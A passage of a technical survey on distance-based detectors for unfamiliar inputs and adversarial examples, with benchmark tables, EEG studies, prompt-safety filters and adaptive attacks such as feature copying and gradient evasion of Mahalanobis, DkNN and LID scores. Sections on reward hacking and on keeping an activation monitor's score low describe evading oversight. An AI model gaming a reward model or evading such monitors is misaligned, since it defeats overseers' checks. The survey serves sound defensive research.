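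Describing the training data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score for one network and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As the model's fit to familiar images worsened, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. For this network and test set, something close to plain Euclidean distance therefore worked better than the original Mahalanobis score.

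### The case for distance scores

Distance scores nevertheless do well on many benchmarks. Lorenz and colleagues took their detectors from OpenOOD, which also provides standard sets of near and far OOD images. Its second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K. The average AUROCs below come from recent results listed in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers.

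| Network and training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.694 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.778 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Near | 0.554 | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.760 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Far | 0.743 | 0.864 | 0.902 | 0.852 |
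| Swin-T, ImageNet | Near | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.768 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Far | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.863 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Near | 0.790 | 0.801 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Far | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.860 |

On far inputs, the relative Mahalanobis and neighbour scores beat softmax confidence with every network. On near inputs they do little or no better, except that the relative Mahalanobis score is still clearly better with ViT-B/16. The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. On near inputs, the plain Mahalanobis distance is little better than guessing with ResNet-50 but almost the best of the four scores with ViT-B/16.

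Results also varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.898 on textures, 0.637 on plants from iNaturalist, and 0.485 on the harder of the two near sets, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a score that measures how far, or how often, a new image's activation statistics fall outside the ranges recorded within clusters of training images. With ViT-B/16 it reached 0.823 on near inputs, the best result in their comparison for that network. Vision-language models do better on some sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO, a near set, with ImageNet as the familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its method detected handwritten digits perfectly and reached 0.918 on images from CIFAR-100.

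Distance scores work best with large pretrained networks. When Müller and Hein combined one such network with Mahalanobis++, the detector missed only 18.4% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, since the network learns features that the 1,000 classes alone would not require. But when they tested 54 networks with softmax confidence, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. That comparison is unfair because ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection, so these networks had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

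### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides find that near inputs are harder to detect, that results vary from network to network, and that pretraining helps. They disagree about how much a detector can improve without examples of what it is supposed to detect. Li and colleagues think that the remaining errors come mostly from the approach itself. Müller and Hein's results suggest that some of these errors are avoidable, because Mahalanobis++ reduced errors without using any unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues did not compare Mahalanobis++ with their labelled classifier. That comparison would show how far a better score could close the gap that they attribute to uninformative directions.

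The other disagreement is about what a detector is for. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the classifier still classifies its images correctly, an alarm is only a nuisance. Li and colleagues stress that many users would rather have a model that handles such changes than one that flags them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by over 10%. OpenOOD v1.5 includes tests of both aims together.

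Distance in a classifier's feature space is a poor way to tell whether an input comes from a foreign source, as the dog example shows. A distance score can still help prevent mistakes if the classifier tends to get the flagged inputs wrong.

Adding an extra class for "anything else", which Li and colleagues consider the most natural remedy, works only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later receives. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

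### Brain recordings that looked too ordinary

The distinction between foreign inputs and likely mistakes is clear in medical data. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used two hospital datasets of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each dataset had more than 1,000 participants. One classifier separated normal from abnormal recordings, and the other diagnosed dementia and milder impairment. They distorted the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as mixing up the electrodes, and measured how well a Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's feature space detected the change. The table gives AUROCs for the mildest and strongest versions of each distortion.

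| Distortion | Normal or abnormal | Dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling rate | 0.548 → 0.654 | 0.544 → 0.640 |
| Channels in the wrong order | 0.583 → 0.775 | 0.604 → 0.799 |
| Filter that removes fast waves | 0.500 → 0.541 | 0.501 → 0.519 |
| Filter that removes slow waves | 0.348 → 0.285 | 0.263 → 0.153 |

Measuring the voltages against a different reference electrode was easier to detect, with AUROCs between 0.786 and 0.925. But filtering out slow waves made the recordings look *more* ordinary than the originals, and stronger filters had a larger effect.

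This may be because the filter removes much of what makes recordings differ from one another, so their features cluster near the centre. A detector that also flagged unusually small distances might catch the filtered recordings. Reversing the score would catch them too, but it would spoil detection of the other distortions, and nobody can know in advance which kind will occur.

Bomatter and Gouk also tested how much detection helps the user. The first classifier was 80.5% accurate on ordinary recordings, but accuracy fell to 67.5% when they added an equal number of recordings with the wrong sampling rate. They compared two ways of deciding when to decline to answer. One rejected recordings with low softmax confidence. The other used a generative model to turn each recording back into noise and rejected the recording if the noise did not look Gaussian.

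| Recordings rejected | Accuracy, ordinary only | Accuracy, ordinary and distorted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Low softmax confidence | 83.8% | 69.3% |
| Noise not Gaussian | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Either | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Softmax confidence picked out difficult recordings but barely detected the distorted ones, while the noise test did the reverse. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity. It fits less well with their view that generative models are also ill-suited to the task. The noise test doesn't rely on likelihood alone. Here, as with pictures of house numbers, likelihood was often higher for the distorted recordings than for the originals. But the distortions were artificial, so the result may not hold for differences between hospitals or patients.

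### Filters for prompts

A language model also computes activations that one can treat as features, so distance scores can be applied to text. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this as a way to reject strange or harmful requests. They collected the activations that ordinary requests for help produced in one layer of a model, computed their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scored a new prompt with activations v by

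s(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) − (v − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (v − μ),

where Σ_diag keeps only the variances on the diagonal of Σ. Subtracting the second distance leaves a score that responds mainly to unusual *combinations* of activations. For example, take two activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about −0.9. If one is above and the other below, it is 18, although each activation is just as far from its own average as before.

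The detector needed no harmful prompts. Its best AUROC for distinguishing harmful prompts from requests for help was about 0.85, in the middle layers of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would mean catching about 43% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate.

Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised the AUROC to 0.94, or about 71% under the same assumption. With ten examples, even a model of 13 million parameters reached 0.86. Ten examples thus made up for a 4,000-fold difference in size, which supports the view that a distance score mainly lacks information about what it should detect. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only how far a prompt is from requests for help. This lets it catch kinds of harm that nobody has listed, but it can also flag odd but harmless prompts.

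Newer filters use the same approach. *Trust The Typical* (2026) models the embeddings of safe prompts alone, using three text encoders, and treats both harmful and off-topic prompts as unfamiliar. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags a prompt that is far from both means in Mahalanobis distance. This could reveal a new type of attack, unless the attack's features lie near the safe mean.

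Text also raises problems that fixed-size images don't. Many methods average the features of all the words in a text, and *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that different texts can have the same average. For example, a text with two words whose feature values are −1 and 1 has the same average as a text with two words whose values are both 0, so a distance computed from the average can't distinguish the two texts.

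Differences in length can also make a score look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adapted an existing score to detect spam and got an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC was only 0.530 for spam and normal messages of similar length, so the score had mostly measured length.

Saghir then found distance scores that ranked texts the wrong way round even after matching for length. The study used nine features to summarise how a small language model processed each text. On hate speech, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of these features scored 0.644, while distance from ordinary texts scored 0.444. On toxic conversations, the classifier scored 0.656 and distance scored 0.457.

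This happens because a group's average squared distance from a reference point equals the squared distance of its centre from that point plus its spread around that centre. Suppose ordinary texts are centred on the reference point with variance 1 in each of nine features, so their average squared distance is 9. A group of hateful texts might have its centre one standard deviation away but a variance of only 0.7 in each feature. Its average squared distance is then 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so these texts tend to look closer than ordinary ones, although their centre is farther away. The filtered EEG recordings may be a similar case.

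To test this explanation, Saghir widened the hateful group until its spread matched that of the ordinary texts, and the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. Matching the spreads made spam detection worse, however, because spam's larger spread had been helping. The reversal also appeared with ironic tweets, but of ten earlier evaluations on other data, five were above chance and five were inconclusive.

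### Marking where a model of human values is valid

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have considered a more ambitious use for such scores. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to rate answers. Its ratings may be unreliable for answers unlike those people compared. One proposal is to estimate the domain of validity of such a learned model of human values, meaning the range of situations in which its ratings can be trusted. Outside that range, the system would act cautiously or ask a person.

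The danger is greatest when a system searches for the answer with the highest rating, because it favours answers that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 answers are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated answer is overrated by about 3.2 on average. If errors are larger for unfamiliar answers, the search will tend to pick unfamiliar ones.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far answers lie, in the reward model's feature space, from those the language model gave before it was trained on the ratings. It compares the distances of normal answers with those of reward-hacking answers, which exploit flaws in the reward model to get a high rating. The comparison covers 15 datasets and three language models, and GPT-4 labeled which answers were reward hacking.

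*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats an answer as unfamiliar if several separately trained reward models rate it very differently. This avoids having to choose a feature space in which to measure distance, but models trained on the same comparisons may share the same mistake.

The problem with the dogs applies here too. A reward model that has learned to tell polite answers from rude ones may have no feature for what makes a new answer dangerous, in which case the distance will be small when a warning is needed. If developers also subtract the distance from the rating during training, the language model learns to produce answers with high ratings and small distances. An adaptive attacker would look for the same kind of answers, even though nobody intends an attack here. Good results on naturally unfamiliar inputs are therefore weak evidence that the distance will remain a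 useful warning.

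## Attacks that also reduce the measured distance

An adaptive attacker can lower a distance score by following its gradient. Researchers have done this to kernel density, DkNN and Mahalanobis detectors, while local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) failed against attacks that did not target it. The size of the change needed to evade detection depends on the data. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, these changes were invisible to people on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST some detectors forced attackers to make changes that people could begin to see.

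### Copying another image's features

The clearest evidence that an attack need not look unusual in feature space is older than most distance detectors. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε.

The objective doesn't include labels, so *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) contrasts the method with attacks that aim directly at a wrong answer. The method still changes the label the network assigns. Sabour and colleagues tested it on Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. The network gave 95 of 100 altered images the guide's label and none the source's.

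The table shows how much of the feature distance between source and guide remained after the attack. A value of 0.12 means that the altered image was 12% as far from the guide as the source had been.

| Largest change per pixel value | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
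| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last hidden layer, the altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour. It was also much closer to the guide than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest training images. A detector based on neighbours or class averages in this layer should therefore score the altered image about the same as the guide, which is an ordinary photograph.

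Sabour and colleagues checked whether the altered images were outliers, though they did not run a distance detector. They fitted a Gaussian to some of the guide's neighbours and found that the altered images were about as likely under it as other nearby natural images. Images from attacks designed only to change the label did not fit in as well with the images around them. The odd position in feature space that a distance detector relies on is therefore a by-product of how the attacker searched, and a different search can avoid it.

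The method worked less reliably on small images. It succeeded on some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Most tests of adaptive attacks use these two datasets, so those results may understate how easily an attacker can copy features in larger photographs.

Feature distances can also be small between images that look completely different. Such pairs are easy to construct, according to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019).

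### Why a small change is enough

Caffenet takes in 154,587 numbers and computes 4,096 features in its last hidden layer, so the attacker controls about 38 inputs for every feature. For a very small perturbation,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. With 38 unknowns per equation, many different perturbations normally produce the same shift in the features, and the attacker needs only one that fits the budget.

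The budget is also larger than it looks, because the input has so many values. Changing every value by 10/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 15.4. Each layer can then stretch it further. If seven layers each stretched a well-chosen perturbation to 1.5 times its length, it would end up about 17 times as long.

The linear approximation explains only part of the effect. When Sabour and colleagues optimised the perturbation using it alone, the altered images kept at least about 80% of their original distance from the guide. The full search recomputes the derivatives after each step, and they change as the perturbation switches units on and off. In the last hidden layer, only 12% of the units active for either the source or the altered image were active for both, compared with 39% for an attack aimed at the label.

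Networks with random weights were about as easy to manipulate as the trained one, as the last column of the table shows. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible. If so, better training data alone would probably not remove the vulnerability.

### Adding the score to the attack

Matching a whole feature vector is more than an attacker needs. A wrong label and a score below the threshold τ are enough, and one way to get both is to minimise

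ℓ(x′) + λ·max(s(x′) − τ, 0)

within the perturbation budget. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, ℓ shrinks as the wrong class overtakes the others. The second term is zero once the score falls below the threshold, so the attacker doesn't waste any of the budget on looking more ordinary than necessary.

In the two-dimensional example from the Mahalanobis detector, an attacker can use the score's gradient to evade detection. The class means were (0, 0) and (4, 0), the feature variances were 1 and 0.04, and the threshold was 5.99. An attack that ended at (3, 1) scored 26, of which 25 came from the second feature. The score there changes 25 times as fast with the second feature as with the first, so descending its gradient mainly reduces the second feature. Moving to (3, 0.4) lowers the score to 5, which is below the threshold, and the label is still wrong.

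If the weight λ is too small, the detector still flags the image. With too large a weight, the easiest way to lower the total may be to move back towards the clean image, which restores the correct label. An attacker can try several weights for each image and keep whichever works.

Some scores count neighbours, so they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. An attacker can instead search using a smooth approximation of the score, then test the result on the real detector. Similarly, anyone who can compute or imitate the score of a monitor that reads a language model's activations can search for inputs that keep that score low.

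### Kernel density on photographs and digits

Carlini and Wagner first tested Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector with their own standard attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image in 80% of cases. A detector that flags low density would therefore tend to flag clean images before attacked ones, so the attacker would not need to adapt the attack to evade it.

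On MNIST the detector did catch the standard attack, so they added a penalty to its objective,

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0),

where K is the density and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty reaches zero only when the altered digit lies in a denser region than half of the training digits, which is much stricter than passing a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. They ran the attack in two stages. The first produced an ordinary adversarial example, and the second started from it and raised the density.

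The attack got past the detector, but the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing something wrong with the digits. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a density detector is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. The same detector did nothing to protect photographs.

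To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density in their attack from 100 random training images instead of all of them. They then gave the attacker only 5% of the training data and the defender the other 95%, and the attack still succeeded with no increase in distortion.

### Smoothing the vote of the neighbours

DkNN is harder to attack with gradients because it counts the labels of the nearest training images at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel's own attack avoided the count by matching the first-layer activations of a single image from another class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that this is stricter than necessary, because the attacker only needs most of the neighbours to have the wrong label, whichever images they are.

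Their attack picks 75 training images xᵢ of one wrong class that are close to the target image in the first layer. It then minimises

Σₗ Σᵢ σ(‖φₗ(xᵢ) − φₗ(x′)‖ − ηₗ),

where φₗ gives the activations of layer l, ηₗ is the average distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour in that layer, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A training image well inside the radius ηₗ contributes almost nothing, and one far outside contributes almost 1. Minimising the sum therefore draws the altered picture within reach of as many wrong-class images as possible, without spending effort on those that are already close enough.

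The table compares the two attacks on MNIST. Distortion and credibility are averages over the successful attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy | L2 distortion | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Copying one image, L∞ budget 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed vote, L∞ budget 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Copying one image, L2 distortion about 3.4 | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smoothed vote, L2 distortion about 3.4 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

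With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the smoothed attack reduced accuracy to zero. In the first layer, the neighbours of the attacked digits generally still came from the true class, but in the last layer almost all of them came from the wrong class. The early layers retained evidence of the true class, as DkNN's design assumes, but the neighbours from the later layers outweighed it.

Most of the attacks still had a DkNN credibility score below 0.1, so the score could have revealed them. But rejecting every input below 0.1 lowers accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST, and still misses 28% of the attacks with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those with a budget of 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to raise the credibility, so an attack that does should avoid rejection more often.

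Sitawarin and Wagner tried this a year later with a stronger attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020). The attack updates the list of relevant training images and the radius as the picture changes, and sometimes starts from a real image of another class. It succeeded against DkNN on all 100 test digits with an average L2 change of 1.75, about 25% more than the 1.40 needed to fool an ordinary network. Fooling a network trained on adversarial examples took a change of 2.83, about twice as much as for the ordinary network.

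The results for credibility are better for the defender. The attack needed an average change of 3.39 to reach a credibility of at least 0.275, and 4.03 to reach the maximum of 1. Changes of that size are clearly visible and make the digit look partly like the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, although a better attack could prove them wrong. However, an attacker rarely needs credibility that high. A detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts any input with credibility above about 0.05, and one of the 2019 attacks reached an average credibility of 0.048 with a change of only 2.16.

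### Local intrinsic dimensionality and confident mistakes

Ma and colleagues had tried to lower the LID during an attack and nearly always failed, which made the score look hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to the gradient-based search. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, but other training images replace those neighbours as the attack changes the image. A step that lowers the LID for one set of neighbours may therefore not lower it for the next.

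An attacker can defeat a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) without taking LID into account. One attack required the wrong class to lead by a large margin and kept every pixel change within 0.015. It reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%, and the LID detector accepted 97% of the altered images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The detector had been trained on FGSM examples or on Carlini-Wagner examples that stopped just past the decision boundary, and apparently neither kind of training enabled it to detect more confident mistakes.

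One remedy is to train the detector on high-confidence attacks too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this on CIFAR-10 with Carlini-Wagner attacks in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The table shows the results when the detector was trained and tested on exactly the same attack.

| Required lead of the wrong class, in logits | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% |
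| 10 | 0.939 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% |

Training on all the confidence levels together was worse still, with a detection rate below 45% for every attack, including the least confident. A variant that also limits the sum of all pixel changes was hard to detect even without a required lead, and one version of it was detected only 43% of the time. Lu and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but the AUROC also fell, so the threshold is not the only problem.

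These results complicate the pattern found with Mahalanobis scores, which usually did best on attacks that ended deep inside the wrong class. An attack that causes a confident mistake can be easier to detect with one distance score but harder with another, so testing a defense at only one stopping point gives little information about how it performs at others.

### Mahalanobis distance and unrecognisable images

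Borji ran an adaptive test of the Mahalanobis detector with an attack that, unlike a classic one, makes a large change to the image without changing the network's original, correct label. The change must have an L2 length above a set minimum. At an L2 length of 16, the CIFAR-10 pictures looked like coloured noise. Five volunteers recognised 8% of them, but the network still classified them all correctly with a confidence of about 1.

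The Mahalanobis detector flagged every such image when the attack had no penalty on distance. Borji then added the penalty λ·d(x′) to the attack, where d is the Mahalanobis distance, and kept the L2 norm of the change at about 12. In the table, success means that the label stayed the same.

| λ | Attack success | Mahalanobis detection | Softmax detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
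| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |

The attack evaded a second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on different images, just as completely. So an attacker needs to know that such a detector is in use, but doesn't need to know its exact means and covariance. The attack also evaded detection on a network trained on adversarial examples.

These experiments don't show how many small, label-changing attacks would evade the detector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a ResNet-18 computes 512 features from them, so around any picture there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which small changes leave the features almost the same. An attacker who wants to keep the label and may change the picture as much as necessary can use these directions. A classic attacker has the harder task of moving the features into another class and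 close to that class's average, with a perturbation no longer than about 1.74 at the usual budget. The detector's 98% success against ordinary PGD attacks would probably fall under an adaptive attack, but we can't estimate from the table how far.

The detector's success against unaware attackers also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50% of the images made without a distance penalty, and the smallest penalty was enough to evade it. A nearest-neighbour detector using cosine distance never flagged the images made without a penalty, even on the ResNet. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so the altered images may have differed mainly in the length of their feature vectors, as PGD images might.

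Other adaptive tests with wrong labels gave similar results. The PixelCNN detector described earlier caught no PGD attacks once the attacker also raised the likelihood, and Sabour and colleagues' altered photographs combined a wrong label with ordinary features. But Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report good detection of adaptive attacks on vision-language models, so the outcome may depend on the model and on how well the attack suits the detector.

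### More layers and random choices

Defenders can measure distance in several layers at once. Sabour and colleagues found that when they matched the guide image in the last hidden layer, the early layers still resembled those of the source image, so a detector that checks all the layers might detect the mismatch. An attacker can respond by minimizing the sum of the penalties for all the layers. Borji did this for two layers and evaded every Mahalanobis-type detector in the test, including those with one covariance matrix shared by all classes and those with a separate matrix for each class.

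Using more layers may still force attackers to make larger changes to the input. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 test, fooling DkNN took an average change of 1.75 with four layers and 1.52 with one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers, because the four-layer version used 75 neighbours and the one-layer version used 5.

Carlini and Wagner had more trouble evading a detector that uses randomness than any distance score. Feinman and colleagues' second detector, which measures how much the output varies when the network randomly switches off activations, caught 75% of standard Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack on it.

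The second adaptive attack succeeded on 98% of images. Carlini and Wagner attacked several randomly thinned copies of the network at once, rather than reducing the measured variation directly. A perturbation that makes all the copies assign the same wrong label also produces little variation. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, which people still could not see. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten they tested that they did not completely break.

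Attackers now routinely counter randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph at random before classifying it, and its designers considered it computationally impossible to attack all the possible choices at once. Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero with an L∞ budget of 0.031. This defence doesn't measure distances, but averaging should work equally well on a randomised distance score if the score is differentiable.

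### Training that makes attacks stand out

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, change how the network is trained so that attacks should be easier to detect, whereas the detectors above use the network as it is. They penalise the squared length of the vector that each block of a residual network adds to its input, so the network learns to separate the classes while moving the data as little as possible.

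They prove that, under their assumptions, this makes similar clean inputs move similarly. The guarantee weakens with distance from the clean data, so attacked images that lie off the surface of natural images can move differently. Their transport detector records the length of each movement and its angle to a fixed vector. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then learns to tell clean from attacked images using these measurements.

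The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Detector and attack | Ordinary training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Transport detector, FGSM | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Mahalanobis detector, FGSM | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Transport detector, AutoAttack | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis detector, AutoAttack | 80.5% | 90.0% |

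The changed training helped the Mahalanobis detector most, by 8.3 percentage points on average over eight attacks. It helped much less on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on a reduced version of ImageNet. The detectors in the table were also trained on the attack they were tested against. When the transport detector was trained only on FGSM, its accuracy against AutoAttack on ordinary networks was 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.3% on CIFAR-100.

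Karkar and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks with wrong labels. In the first, the attacker learned only whether the detector had flagged an image. As a result, 6.8% of the attacks that the transport detector had caught now evaded it, compared with 12.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. In the second, the attacker knew which features the transport detector used and attacked them directly. This raised the transport detector's figure to 14%, so its detection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 85%.

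That is a much better result than most detectors achieve, but it may be partly because attacks are hard to search for against a random forest, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. DkNN and the LID detector also held up well against their designers' own adaptive attacks, and both failed when someone else found a better attack. The 14% is best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

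### What a real attacker knows

An attacker outside the laboratory may not know the network's weights or even that a detector exists, which can make an attack harder. When Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network using only a similar network trained on other data, they needed an average distortion of 5.1 to succeed 98% of the time, compared with 2.05 when they had full access. Borji's large changes also transferred poorly between networks. A second network correctly labelled only 10% of the ImageNet photographs that had been altered to keep their label on the first.

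However, these figures show the benefit of hiding the *classifier*, and hiding the detector adds much less. In the same MNIST experiment, training the network to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class raised the required distortion only from 5.1 to 5.3. Kernel density and Mahalanobis detectors fitted on data that the attacker had never seen gave no extra protection. A defender who builds on a publicly available network and keeps only the distance threshold secret therefore gains less than one who hides the network.

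Athalye and colleagues argue that in a convincing test, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training method and be able to query the system. They also argue that limiting the attacker's computing time proves little, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack instead of one is no more robust.

### How to test a detector

The failures of past tests suggest some practical checks. Ma and colleagues' attack on the LID detector almost never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such an attack could replace the image with any other, so a success rate far below 100% shows that the search got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger perturbation limit doesn't lead to more successes.

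The choice of objective matters as much as the number of steps. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomised detector failed because no single weight in the objective suited the search. The measured variation was based on softmax probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude between images. Replacing the objective raised the success rate to 98% against the same detector.

Results should also use the most successful attack on each image. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, robustness is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

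A detector can also rely on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked MNIST digits vary unusually in directions in which clean digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits and slightly above zero after an attack. The last 74 of the 784 directions account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data, so a barely visible change in those directions would enormously change a score that divides by the variance. An attacker can avoid changing the image in those directions, and Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples that do so. On CIFAR-10, clean and attacked images did not differ in this way even without that precaution. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on more than MNIST and reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

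## Why reliable detection implies reliable classification

Each of the broken detectors above looked reliable until someone found an attack that got past it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector that is reliable against every attack of size ε can be used to build a classifier that is reliable against every attack of size ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to run. Researchers know roughly how good the best robust classifiers are, so if a detector's claimed reliability implies a much better classifier, there is reason to doubt the claim even before anyone finds an attack.

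### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let f be a classifier combined with its distance detector. It returns the classifier's label if s(x) ≤ τ and ⊥, meaning "rejected", if s(x) > τ.

For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk at distance ε is the probability that a random clean input x with label y has a weak point nearby:

R(ε) = P(some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y).

Here d is any metric, such as L2 or L∞ distance. With the option to reject, the robust risk is

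R_rej(ε) = P(f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}).

Rejecting an altered input now counts as a success, but rejecting the clean input still counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected every input would have zero risk. Robust accuracy, with or without rejection, is 1 minus the corresponding risk.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that f has robust risk β with rejection at distance ε. Tramèr's classifier g handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows.

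1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts it, return the label that f gives.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess a label at random.

The theorem states that g has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. To prove it, take a clean input x on which f is robust, and an altered version x̂ within ε/2 of x. If f accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, since x itself is within ε/2 and f accepts it. The search might find some other accepted input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

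d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Within that distance, f gives only the correct label or a rejection, so x′ has the correct label. Therefore g is robust at ε/2 wherever f is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as f on clean inputs, because it copies every label that f gives.

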